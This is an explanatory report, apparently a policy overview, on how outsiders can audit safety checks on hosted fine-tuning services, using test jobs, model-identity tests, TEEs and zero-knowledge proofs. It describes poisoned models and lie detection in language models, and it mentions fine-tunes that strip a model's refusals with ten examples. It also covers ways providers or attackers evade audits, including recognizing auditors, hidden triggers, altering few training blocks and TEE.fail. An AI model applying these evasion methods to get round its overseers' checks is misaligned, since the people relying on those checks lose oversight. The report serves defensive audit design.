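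A detector can also do well if it targets one kind of attack. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) presents a method for finding models trained to misbehave on a particular task. In one experiment, the method identified the right task for 15 of 16 successfully poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 18 clean ones. That is too few clean models to rule out a false positive rate of 15%, and the result does not cover other kinds of attack.

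Adversarial fine-tunes resemble the models in Taylor and colleagues' game more than they resemble the overt saboteurs, because the customer chooses the training data and wants the model to pass. A provider that reports good results from a deep audit should therefore say whether the people who made the test models were trying to fool the auditor.

### Can an auditor trade access for more data?

If a provider refuses to share a model's internals, an auditor might be able to compensate with more queries or a more sophisticated analysis. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this idea on three auditing tasks. For each task, they trained small neural networks to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the model these networks had access to, how many queries they could make, and how large they were, using size as a proxy for the auditor's computing power.

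The answer depended on the task:

| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger network; access to internals rarely helped |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internals |
| Detect when a language model is lying | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one layer of activations, then more examples |

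The first task depends only on the model's outputs, so more outputs give a better estimate. The same logic applies to much of what an outsider would measure on a fine-tuning service, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests or how many harmless datasets the service rejects. For these questions, running more test jobs should help more than inspecting the model's internals.

On the second task, an auditor that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5), however many queries it made. The false responses were plausible ones that the model had given to other inputs, so the prediction alone didn't reveal the switch. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and seeing the layers inside the classifier raised it by roughly another 0.11.

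If a fine-tuning provider reports only that a model passed its evaluation, an auditor cannot tell whether the result came from that model, another model or no test at all. The auditor needs evidence linking the result to that model, such as the individual answers and their scores.

The exact numbers do not apply to other settings, though. The classifiers had only five input features each, and the researchers did not test what happens when a developer also fabricates the internal evidence. They also did not vary access to training data or weights, so their results cannot be compared directly with those of Egler and colleagues.

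In the lie-detection task, which used full-sized language models, access to the layer of activations closest to the output raised the auditor's AUROC by 0.13 on average, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. More examples partly made up for missing access. With 3,000 conversations and no activations, the AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.92 for 100 conversations and one layer. A provider could apparently share a single layer without reducing detection accuracy much, although for one of the four models, deeper layers continued to improve detection.

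The detectors' AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. More access and more data sometimes made detection of other kinds worse, probably because the detectors learned details specific to the lies in their training data. This may be the most important result for fine-tuning services, because detectors for adversarial fine-tunes could easily have the same weakness.

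### The case for more access, and its costs

Casper and colleagues made the general argument for deeper access in 2024, before most of these experiments. They point out that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so black-box auditors mainly find the failures they think to look for. A developer who learns what the tests are can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors with white-box access can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, which is usually much more efficient than trial and error. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit may do harm by giving the public unjustified confidence in a system.

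The experiments on fine-tuned models strongly support only part of this argument. They show that an auditor needs more than the ability to question a model, but the clearest gains came from access to the training data, which is outside-the-box access. Results from access to weights and activations are mixed, though they may improve as the tools do. Egler and colleagues expect that access to activations would improve their agent but did not test this.

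One of providers' two main objections to sharing more is that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues answer that a provider can let auditors run white-box tests remotely without letting them copy the weights, or have them work in a secure room on its premises. They also note that AI companies regularly recruit each other's staff, who may take more secrets with them than an auditor would. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already handle sensitive information under strict rules. These are good answers, but a remote system that is both flexible and secure remains difficult to build.

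These measures do less to address the other objection, customers' privacy. The training data may include medical notes or legal contracts, and it belongs to customers who never agreed to an audit. Sharing only the activations would not fully protect these customers. When Minder and colleagues amplified what a model had learned, the model produced text that closely resembled its training data.

The low base rate of attacks strengthens this objection. In the example of 100,000 jobs, an auditor who opened every flagged dataset would read the data of 999 innocent customers to find 56 attacks.

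An auditor can measure much of what matters without looking at any customer's data. They can estimate the detection rate by submitting their own adversarial jobs and asking the provider for the complete internal record of each one. They can put an upper bound on the false positive rate using only the total number of flags. If the check flags 1,055 of 100,000 jobs and attacks are rare, the false positive rate cannot be much above 1.1%, because at most 1,055 jobs were flagged wrongly.

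Neither method would show how many real attacks the check has missed. In this example, 44 would be among the almost 99,000 jobs that raised no alarm. An auditor who picked jobs at random would have to examine nearly 7,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one attack, and would still have to recognize it.

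## Is the service an outsider tests the one other customers get?

Test jobs and audits tell outsiders about other customers' jobs only if the provider handles them all in the same way. That assumption can fail because the provider recognizes the tester, because safeguards differ between accounts or platforms, because the provider changes the service after the test, or because the model it runs is not the one it names. Each problem can come from deception or from the ordinary running of a large service:

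| Problem | Deliberate version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| The provider recognizes the tester | Staff block the tester's prohibited jobs by hand | Account monitoring restricts a new customer who submits strange data |
| Safeguards differ | Known auditors get stricter checks | Contracts, regions and cloud platforms have different rules |
| The service changes | The provider loosens a threshold once the audit ends | The provider updates a classifier or fixes a fault |
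| The model does not match its name | The provider substitutes a cheaper model to save money | The provider redirects an old name to a newer model |

Test results alone rarely show which version of a service an outsider has tested. Researchers have found many differences and unannounced changes in AI services, but little proof of intent. Most of their evidence concerns models in use rather than the checks on fine-tuning.

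### When a company recognizes its auditor

An example comes from advertising. Meta's Ad Library lets regulators and researchers search for fraudulent ads by keyword. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the ads it found. This made the platform look cleaner to the regulators than it was.

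A fine-tuning provider could do something similar with little effort. Suppose a service misses 10% of prohibited datasets and a known auditor submits 60 of them. About six should get through. One employee could stop those six by hand, which would give the service a perfect score.

Godinot and colleagues prove a similar result for fairness audits, which compare how often a model gives two groups a favorable answer. If the true gap is *d*, the auditor tolerates a gap of *ε*, and the smaller group has *n* people in the test, the company must change at least (*d* − *ε*) × *n* answers to pass. With 200 people in each group, a company whose gap is one percentage point over the limit might pass by changing only two answers.

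Researchers call this kind of manipulation fairwashing. The term also covers misleading explanations that make a discriminatory model's decisions look fair. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes a harder-to-catch version, in which a developer searches many models and presents a favorable one. The chosen model is unedited, so an auditor who retrains it from the same code and data will find nothing wrong. A fine-tuning provider could likewise try many versions of a safety test and publish the error rates of the best one. Registering the selection procedure in advance would make this harder.

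One defense is to plant canaries, test cases whose true answers the auditor already knows from another source. If the company changes *m* of *n* answers, the auditor has *k* canaries, and each canary has a probability *q* of going unrecognized, the chance of catching the manipulation is

1 − (1 − q·m/n)ᵏ

With six changed verdicts among 60 jobs, ten canaries and *q* = 0.8, the chance is 57%. An auditor of a fine-tuning service could raise this chance by choosing the canaries well. The provider only needs to change the verdicts on datasets that would otherwise get through, so the most useful canaries are close variations of datasets that recently got through for an ordinary customer. If the service keeps accepting these from customers but rejects them from the auditor, it is probably treating the auditor differently.

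Godinot and colleagues also propose hiding from the company which answers the auditor will use. The company answers a large set of questions, and the auditor retrieves a random subset through a cryptographic method that conceals the choice. In calculations for three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of catching manipulation. The comparison may overstate the improvement, because it uses the minimum number of changes needed to fool an ordinary audit but a number that would be enough, and perhaps more than necessary, to fool the new one.

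For fine-tuning, this method would suit dataset screening better than post-training evaluation, because evaluation would require a full training run for every dataset in the large set. The provider would still know that an audit was happening and could screen the whole set more strictly, which only a comparison with ordinary accounts would reveal.

### Why flexible systems are harder to audit

A company can also answer an auditor truthfully and then change its model. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assume that the auditor can repeat the original questions, so the new model must give the same answers to those, but the company can change every other answer. They asked how far the company could then move the gap between two groups, and whether an auditor could limit the movement by choosing better questions.

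If the company's models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, choosing better questions does not help. The largest possible difference in the gap between two models that agree on every audited answer is

2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

With no audit, the difference can be as large as 2. An auditor who tests 10% of each group lowers that maximum only to 1.8. The maximum depends on how many people the auditor tests from each group, not which ones, so no strategy for choosing them beats picking at random.

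The proof covers models that give yes-or-no answers about a finite set of cases. It assumes the auditor knows each case's group and the type of model the company uses. In experiments on three tabular datasets, more flexible models generally left more room for manipulation. Simple linear models left little room on the two larger datasets.

None of these experiments involved a language model or a fine-tuning service. But a screening system can be just as flexible, because a provider can add almost any rule to it, including one that repeats the audited verdicts and applies a looser threshold to everything else. The assumption that the company must repeat its answers may not even hold here, since a provider could explain a changed verdict as a routine update. An auditor therefore has to return with new jobs, because the results from one set may not last, however carefully it was chosen.

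### Differences between accounts and platforms

Providers disclose some differences between customers. Google's prompt logging depends on the customer's contract, and Microsoft lets some customers loosen the filters on their own applications. FAR.AI's experiments also suggested that OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock screened training data differently. A test on one account or platform may therefore be weak evidence about another, even if every provider is honest.

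Rules can also depend on how a customer reaches a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting some requests for very short answers from its GPT-4.1 models when the requests came through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers. OpenAI still accepted such requests when customers sent them directly. The restriction blocked an inexpensive monitoring method, although there is no evidence that OpenAI intended this.

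### Do two endpoints serve the same model?

An endpoint is the address to which customers send prompts for a particular model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether two endpoints serve the same model. Because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the tester collects many answers to the same prompts from both endpoints and checks whether answers from different endpoints resemble each other as much as answers from the same endpoint do.

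For each prompt, the researchers scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the endpoints is then

D = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If both endpoints serve the same model, D should be close to zero. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups give a D at least as large.

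In simulations with about 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared, the median detection rate for compressed or watermarked models was 77.4%, with a false positive rate of 5%. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, comparing each with the weights Meta had published. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than $1. All of Azure's endpoints passed, while several of Amazon Bedrock's failed, so the same model name did not guarantee the same behavior on both platforms.

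A failed test does not show deception, because the provider may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its software. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

Later research looked at providers who try to evade such tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could recognize well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, or substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. It also reports that classifiers trained to tell compressed models from the originals by their writing did no better than guessing. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder for providers to recognize,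 because its prompts resemble ordinary traffic and it requests only one answer to each. The tester compares that answer with many from a trusted local copy of the model.

Legitimate differences in how providers configure the same model are just as much of an obstacle. Providers often don't document their settings, and a test that doesn't allow for these differences can wrongly flag an honest provider. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, adapted the two earlier tests to allow for a range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests, neither adapted test could detect a provider that answered 10% of them with another model. TokenRhythm's own method detected the main substitutes in 33% to 100% of simulated audits, depending on the model and settings, and raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on any of 26 honest endpoints. It failed to detect substitution with one older release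 of the same model.

These methods need a copy of the genuine model's weights, which outsiders do not have for closed models such as GPT or Claude. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead compares a reseller's endpoint with a reference endpoint. The comparison can show that the two differ, but it depends on the reference endpoint being genuine.

The risk is greatest with unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three of them, and 11 failed an identity check. Harmfulness scores also differed from those of the official services, and some were nearly twice as high. A researcher who measured refusals through such a reseller could easily publish results about the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues treat the failed checks as evidence that the actual models differed from the advertised ones, but not as proof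 of what the operators intended.

### What identity tests miss

Identity tests compare what models write, so they cannot show whether a provider screens datasets before fine-tuning. If the provider stopped screening, its base models would give the same answers and still pass every identity test. Nor can these tests detect changes to post-training evaluation, which blocks or releases a model without altering it. An inference-time filter can change answers, but only to prompts that trigger it, and a request to continue a Wikipedia paragraph, as in Gao and colleagues' test, would rarely trigger one.

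Fine-tuned models are harder to check because the tester has no trusted copy to compare them with. The base model won't do, since fine-tuning is supposed to change it, and the customer never receives the fine-tuned weights. Training on the same data through another platform would not produce an exact copy either, because training is partly random and the platforms may use different settings.

Identity tests can still help a tester audit the safeguards. The tester can use them to confirm that the base model stayed the same between two rounds of test jobs, or that a fine-tuned model has not changed since the tester studied it. If refusals become less common while the model appears unchanged, a change to the filters becomes a more likely explanation.

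### How often do services change?

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared each endpoint's next-token probabilities over time. They found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Azure had two in 1.6 years of combined monitoring across four endpoints. OpenAI had none in 6.9 years across 19 endpoints, though its true rate could be as high as about 0.43 per endpoint per year at the 95% confidence level.

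The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When asked about the suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius would not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

A later method needs only the text of the answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the model's answer, because even a tiny change to the model can change which one is more likely. In 23 days, they identified lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. In January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Anyone who missed the notice could have tested the new model believing it was the old one.

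Some changes to a service are accidental. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A small test during that period could have produced misleading results.

These studies do not measure how often providers change their checks on fine-tuning. If the checks changed independently at the same average rate of 0.86 a year, there would be a 35% chance of at least one change in the six months after a test. The true rate could be much higher or lower, and an outsider monitoring only the models would not notice the difference.

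### Countermeasures and their costs

A tester can look for special treatment by comparing a known auditor's account with one that looks like an ordinary customer's. The tester writes 120 prohibited datasets and randomly assigns half to each account. Suppose the service blocks all 60 from the auditor but only 54 from the other account. If the service treated both accounts alike, the chance of all six misses falling on the ordinary account would be about 1.4%. The accounts should have the same region, contract and length of history, because a mismatch in any of these could also explain the result.

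Testing through unannounced accounts costs little more than the jobs themselves, but opening one may break the provider's terms, and identity checks may reveal that it belongs to a tester. The provider may also monitor a new account more strictly than an established one. Submitting jobs through ordinary customers avoids this problem, but they would have to agree and could lose accounts their businesses depend on. A provider could reduce these risks by authorizing a set number of test jobs over the next year without learning which accounts will submit them.

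The version labels and dated lists of changes suggested earlier for a disclosure form would also help a tester explain a changed result, as Together AI's changelog did. The provider would need to keep better records, and possibly older versions of the checks for comparison. Testers would have to take the provider's word that a label is accurate unless something like hardware proof ties it to the software that ran, and a list of changes helps only if it is complete. Repeated testing does not depend on the provider's cooperation in this way, but it costs money and produces false alarms.

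### Catching a change within a month

Suppose a service normally misses 1% of prohibited datasets, and a tester wants a 95% chance of noticing within 30 days if the miss rate rises to 20%. The tester could submit four newly written prohibited datasets every week. If any produces a usable model, the tester immediately submits ten more and reports a change if at least one of those also produces a usable model.

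After the miss rate rises to 20%, the chance of reporting the change in any one week is

(1 − 0.8⁴) × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.59 × 0.89 ≈ 0.53

Even if the change comes just after a weekly test, four more tests will follow within 28 days. The chance that at least one of them leads to a report is

1 − (1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 0.95

If nothing changes, the same plan produces a false report about once every five years. The weekly jobs would cost about $62 a year at GPT-4.1 mini's training price, and the follow-up jobs would add a few dollars. That price is useful only for comparison, because OpenAI is closing the service.

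A single monthly test of 14 datasets would also have about a 95% chance of producing the first warning, but the tester would wait longer for it on average. With the weekly plan, the tester would detect most large changes sooner for only slightly more money.

Smaller changes are much harder to catch. If the miss rate rose from 1% to 5%, a tester following the weekly plan would have only about a 27% chance of detecting the change within the month. The tester would need to submit 59 prohibited datasets a month to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, and at that volume a service that hadn't changed would produce at least one miss in almost half of all months. The tester also wouldn't detect a change that affected only kinds of data they don't submit.

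## Can cryptography or trusted hardware prove that the checks ran?

A version label on a test result is only as reliable as the provider that issues it. Cryptography and trusted hardware can tie the label to the software that ran, so outsiders could check it themselves. Trusted hardware is probably fast enough to do this for dataset screening now, but it gives the least protection against the machines' owner, who is usually the provider in hosted fine-tuning. Zero-knowledge proofs need no special hardware, but they are too slow for most work with large models. Researchers also built most existing systems to protect a customer from a dishonest provider, whereas the public wants proof about other customers' jobs.

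### Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

A cryptographic commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Suppose a provider wants to commit to a pass threshold of 10%. It joins the threshold to a long random number and runs both through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. It then publishes the fingerprint. If an auditor later asks for the threshold, the provider reveals it along with the random number, and the auditor recomputes the fingerprint. The provider can't claim that the threshold was 15%, because that would give a different fingerprint. The random number stops outsiders from discovering the threshold by trying every percentage.

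A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and tells them nothing else. In a standard example, Ann has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Ben, who is color-blind. Ben hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colors differ but still doesn't know which ball is red. Proofs about computer programs use algebra instead of balls. In principle, a provider could use one to prove that a private dataset passed a secret screening program.

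A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs a program in memory designed to keep the rest of the computer from reading or changing it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains how attestation works. The TEE computes a fingerprint of the program when it loads, and later signs a statement containing that fingerprint and a second one covering the input and output. Anyone with the program's source code can compute the expected value of the first fingerprint and check the signature with a public key from the chip maker or cloud company.

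For example, suppose a published screening program rejects any file with five or more banned phrases. If the provider quietly changes "five" to "fifty", the program's fingerprint no longer matches the published code. Jin, Duan and colleagues tested this kind of tampering on their own system. They changed the program in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the output in another 100, and verification detected the tampering every time.

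### How AFTUNE checks a training run

The most practical system for checking hosted fine-tuning itself is AFTUNE, which Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed for customers who never receive the model's weights. Running a whole training job inside a TEE is too slow. With a small image model, it took 31 times as long as ordinary training, and large language models don't fit in the TEE's memory at all. AFTUNE therefore trains at full speed on ordinary hardware and uses the TEE only to check samples afterwards:

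1. Before training, the provider publishes a fingerprint of the base model. The customer computes a fingerprint of the dataset, and the two sides agree on the training settings.
2. The provider divides the job into blocks. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and training adjusts it in a series of steps, so the job forms a grid. With 32 layers and 128 steps, blocks of four layers by eight steps give 8 × 16 = 128 blocks.
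3. During training, the provider saves the model's state at the edges of each block. This includes the values that pass between layers and the weights before and after the block's steps. The provider sends the customer a fingerprint of each saved state.
4. Once the customer has all the fingerprints, they choose some blocks at random.
5. A TEE on the provider's side loads the starting state of each chosen block, confirms that it matches its fingerprint, and repeats the calculation. It compares the result with the saved one, allowing for small rounding differences, and tells the customer only whether the block passed.

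The customer can rely on fingerprints that the provider computes because the blocks form a chain, with each block starting from the state where the previous one ended. The chain begins with the published base model and the customer's own data, and the provider can't change either without causing a fingerprint mismatch. The provider must also supply the fingerprints before it learns which blocks the customer will check. Otherwise, it could train those blocks honestly and tamper with the rest.

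The table shows the measured overhead for two open models. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

| Model and method | Extra training time | Storage for 2,048 examples | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 18–36% | 131–201 GB | 21–76 seconds |
| Qwen3 14B, full fine-tuning | 11–28% | 179–304 GB | 30–122 seconds |
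| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 16–17% | 115–118 GB | 34 seconds |
| Qwen3 14B, LoRA | 13–14% | 151–152 GB | 41 seconds |

Larger blocks reduce training time and storage but take longer to check. The full fine-tuning figures are for SGD, a simple training algorithm. With AdamW, which keeps extra information about every weight, the overhead for Llama rose from 21% to 33%.

Storage may be the bigger obstacle. Even in the least demanding full fine-tuning setup for Llama, the provider stores about 64 MB per training example. A job with 100,000 examples would need roughly 6 TB, which the provider would have to keep until the customer finished checking.

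### What a random sample can miss

The calculation is the same as for test jobs. If the provider tampered with a share *p* of the blocks and the customer checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one altered block is about

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of the blocks are altered and 300 are checked at random, the chance of checking at least one altered block is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. Each check takes 48 seconds for Llama in a middle setting, so one TEE would need about four hours to check all 300.

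If the provider altered only one of 100,000 blocks, the same 300 checks would catch it 0.3% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching it, the customer would have to check 95,000 blocks, which would take one TEE 53 days. The customer could split the work among many TEEs, but would still pay to check nearly every block. A clever attacker would therefore alter as few blocks as possible. Changing the weights in one block can be enough to do damage, because the rest of the training builds on the altered weights and passes every check.

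A customer who knows what to look for can do better than sampling from all the blocks at random. Jin, Zhang and colleagues consider a provider that slips 1,401 harmful examples into the training data, which would affect at least 22 of the blocks that take in data. If the customer checked 10% of the blocks that take in data and no others, they would have a 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90% chance of catching the change.

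AFTUNE can also check that an answer came from the model the customer trained, which would help with models that don't match their names. This check slowed the two language models by 4–15%. It requires the provider to run the model at higher numerical precision than many services use, because rounding errors at lower precision are large enough to hide tampering.

### Are zero-knowledge proofs fast enough?

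Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a TEE, but for large models they usually require too much computation to be practical. Jin, Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters produced a single token correctly. If every token needed a separate 15-minute proof, proving the answers to 330 harmful requests, at 200 tokens each, would take almost two years. Training is even harder to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) cites a system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, a small image model.

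*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for LoRA. Before training begins, the trainer commits to the dataset, the base model and a list of rules, and can register all three with an independent notary. The proof shows that the finished model came from that base model, that data and those settings. Each training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, depending on how many weights the trainer added. At the lower figure, a job with 1,000 steps would take one machine under five hours to prove. The final proof was about 4 MB, and a laptop could verify it in about 0.2 seconds.

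These times are surprisingly short. Each step covered 64 examples of up to 2,048 tokens, and even with LoRA the calculation has to pass through all the model's layers. Proving one token from a 13-billion-parameter model can take 15 minutes, so it is hard to see how proving a whole step could take seconds. A much smaller base model would explain part of the gap. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training as a field only beginning to build prototypes. Another team should reproduce the result before a regulator or provider relies on it.

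The system by Akgül and colleagues can also prove that training stayed within quotas, such as a maximum number of medical examples. This comes close to proving that a dataset passed a screening, but the proof relies on the labels attached to the examples, so it would still be valid if someone labeled a harmful example "general". Proving that the labels are right would require proving that a classifier was run on every example, which would take more computation.

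Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, avoid proving the training at all. They prove a limit on how far the weights moved. If W₀ is a block of the base model's weights and W* is the same block after fine-tuning, the change is Δ = W* − W₀. The proof can show any one of three things:

- the total size of the change is at most ε, where the size is √(Σ Δᵢⱼ²)
- the change has a rank of at most *r*, which means that it is a sum of *r* simple patterns, as in LoRA
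- at most *k* individual weights changed

The first of these proofs multiplies the changes by a random series of +1s and −1s and adds up the results. A small overall change almost always gives a small total, while a large one often gives a large total, so repeating the test about 40 times exposes most violations. The verifier learns only that every total was small enough. In 500 trials where the change was 50% over the limit, the proof caught the violation 498 times.

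The full proof for GPT-2 was 1.7 MB and took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to verify. The prototype simulated part of the cryptography, so a finished system could be faster or slower. GPT-2 is also an old model with 124 million parameters, and today's models are much larger.

A bigger problem is that the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger. Fine-tuning on ten examples was once enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. If a provider trains every customer's model with rank-8 LoRA, every adversarial fine-tune on the service will pass a rank-8 test. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits how the weights change, not how the model behaves, and they recommend testing behavior separately.

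### A cheap test that customers can run themselves

*vTune*, by Zhang, Pal and colleagues, describes a method that needs no cooperation from the provider. The customer takes a few training examples, adds a trigger phrase to the end of each question, and puts an unlikely "signature" phrase at the start of each answer. After training, the customer asks the model questions that contain the trigger. A model that never saw the data has almost no chance of producing the signature, so a model that produces it almost certainly trained on at least some of the data.

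The marked examples made up about 0.5% of most datasets and added about 1% to the provider's work. The method worked every time on OpenAI's service, with both GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. But it can't show how many times the provider went through the data or which training method it used. It also may not show that the provider used most of the data. In one experiment, a model learned the signature from five marked examples. If a dataset of 10,000 has 50 marked examples, a provider that trained on a random tenth of the dataset would include five on average.

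In the same experiments, Zhang, Pal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to search 11 datasets for hidden patterns, and it found the trigger and signature in only one. These markers were harmless, but some attackers use the same kind of hidden trigger, which screening may also miss.

### Proof for customers is not proof for the public

AFTUNE, Verifiable Fine-Tuning and vTune all address a customer's worry that the provider has cut corners or altered the job. The public has a different worry, that a customer will submit harmful data and the provider will train on it faithfully. Every block of that job would pass AFTUNE's checks, because the provider used exactly the data the customer sent.

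A customer who suspects that the provider has cheated will want to run the checks and report a failure, but one whose harmful dataset skipped the screening will gladly stay silent. Any proof meant for the public therefore has to work without that customer's help, and without revealing everyone else's private data.

A few systems come closer to what the public needs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets a provider commit to its data and weights and then prove facts about them to outsiders, such as whether the training data included certain copyrighted works. The paper demonstrates this on image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which are far smaller than the models that customers fine-tune. With zkLLMPoT, a provider could prove how well a secret model performs on test data chosen by an auditor.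 That resembles post-training evaluation, but the proof doesn't cover the training data, so it can't show that anyone screened it.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a TEE to run safety tests on a model. The test questions can stay secret from the provider and the weights from the auditor, and the signed result goes into a public log. The prototype tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU, and would have taken about 15 hours instead of eight minutes. Most of the difference came from using a general-purpose processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU with its own TEE could reduce the overhead to about five times. *PAL*M* (2026) describes how to attest fine-tuning and evaluation using an Intel TEE together with an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

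Dataset screening is easier to run in a TEE because the classifier can be much smaller than the model the customer is training. The best available comparison is Jin, Duan and colleagues' proof-of-guardrail, which attests that a safety filter ran before an AI agent replied to a user. The TEE increased response time by 34% on average. The computer cost 18.5 times as much to rent as a basic one, but only $0.19 an hour.

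An attestation can cover less than it seems to. In the experiment, the safety filter ran on another company's servers, and the program in the TEE only sent requests to it. The signature proved that the program had called the filter, but the user still had to trust the other company to run the right one. For the attestation to cover the screening, the filter itself should run inside the TEE.

### A design for attested screening

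A provider could combine these techniques to show the public that it screens every job. First, it would publish a commitment, with a version number and start date, to the screening program, the classifier's weights, the threshold, the tests for finished models and any rules for exemptions. An independent auditor would read the full contents in confidence, because the commitment alone wouldn't reveal whether the program approves everything.

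The provider would then run the screening and the evaluation in TEEs, which would sign a record for each job:

| Part of the record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A job number, in unbroken sequence | Makes a missing record visible |
| A fingerprint of the dataset, combined with a random number | Lets the customer confirm that the record covers their file without revealing the file to others |
| The version of the screening and evaluation | Shows which committed program and threshold applied |
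| The screening verdict | Shows whether training was allowed to start |
| A fingerprint of the finished model and each saved copy | Connects the evaluation to the models the customer can use |
| The evaluation verdict, including crashes and exemptions | Shows whether the provider should have released the model |
| The TEE's signature | Makes the record hard to forge |

The records would go into a public log in which every entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it. The provider could not delete or edit an old entry without changing all the later ones. Several outside organizations would keep copies, so the provider could not show different versions of the log to different people.

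Gaps in the job numbers would reveal a record that the provider had removed, but not a job that never received a number. Customers could detect such omissions by looking for their own records. If a provider left out 1% of jobs at random, 300 randomly chosen customers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing record, as with AFTUNE's blocks. But a provider that left out a job as a favor to a customer would not be choosing at random, and that customer would not report the missing record.

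The log therefore needs a second control at the point of use. All requests to fine-tuned models could pass through a small gateway program in a TEE. The gateway would forward a request only if the log recorded that the model had passed both checks, and it would publish a daily count of the models it served. An auditor could compare this count with the log and the provider's billing records. But no log can rule out a second, secret service with no gateway. Finding one would take an inspection of the provider's systems or a tip from an employee.

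The public would see how many jobs the provider ran and how many it rejected, but no training data. Some providers may consider these totals commercially sensitive. They could publish the log entries with a delay, although outsiders would then take longer to notice a problem.

### What the design assumes

The design depends most on the security of the trusted execution environment (TEE), and recent attacks make that dependence a serious weakness. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, a cheap and fairly simple attack that defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on the Intel and AMD systems, so breaking those also breaks GPU attestation, according to SecurityWeek. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a fix.

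The attacker needs physical access to the computer and control of its operating system. A fine-tuning provider that runs its own data center has both, so this requirement is less reassuring here than in most uses of TEEs, where it rules out criminals on the internet. If the provider's staff extracted the keys that sign attestations, they could produce valid-looking records for checks that never ran. AFTUNE explicitly excludes attacks on TEEs from its analysis.

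A provider could reduce the risk by running the checks on hardware that another company controls. A small provider could rent TEEs from a cloud company, but Microsoft, Google and Amazon own their clouds, so they would need to rent from a competitor or let inspectors examine the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several kinds of TEE, so that each outsider can decide which one to trust. This makes it harder to deceive outsiders with a forged result, but it makes a leak more likely, because an attacker who breaks any one of the TEEs can read the private data inside it.

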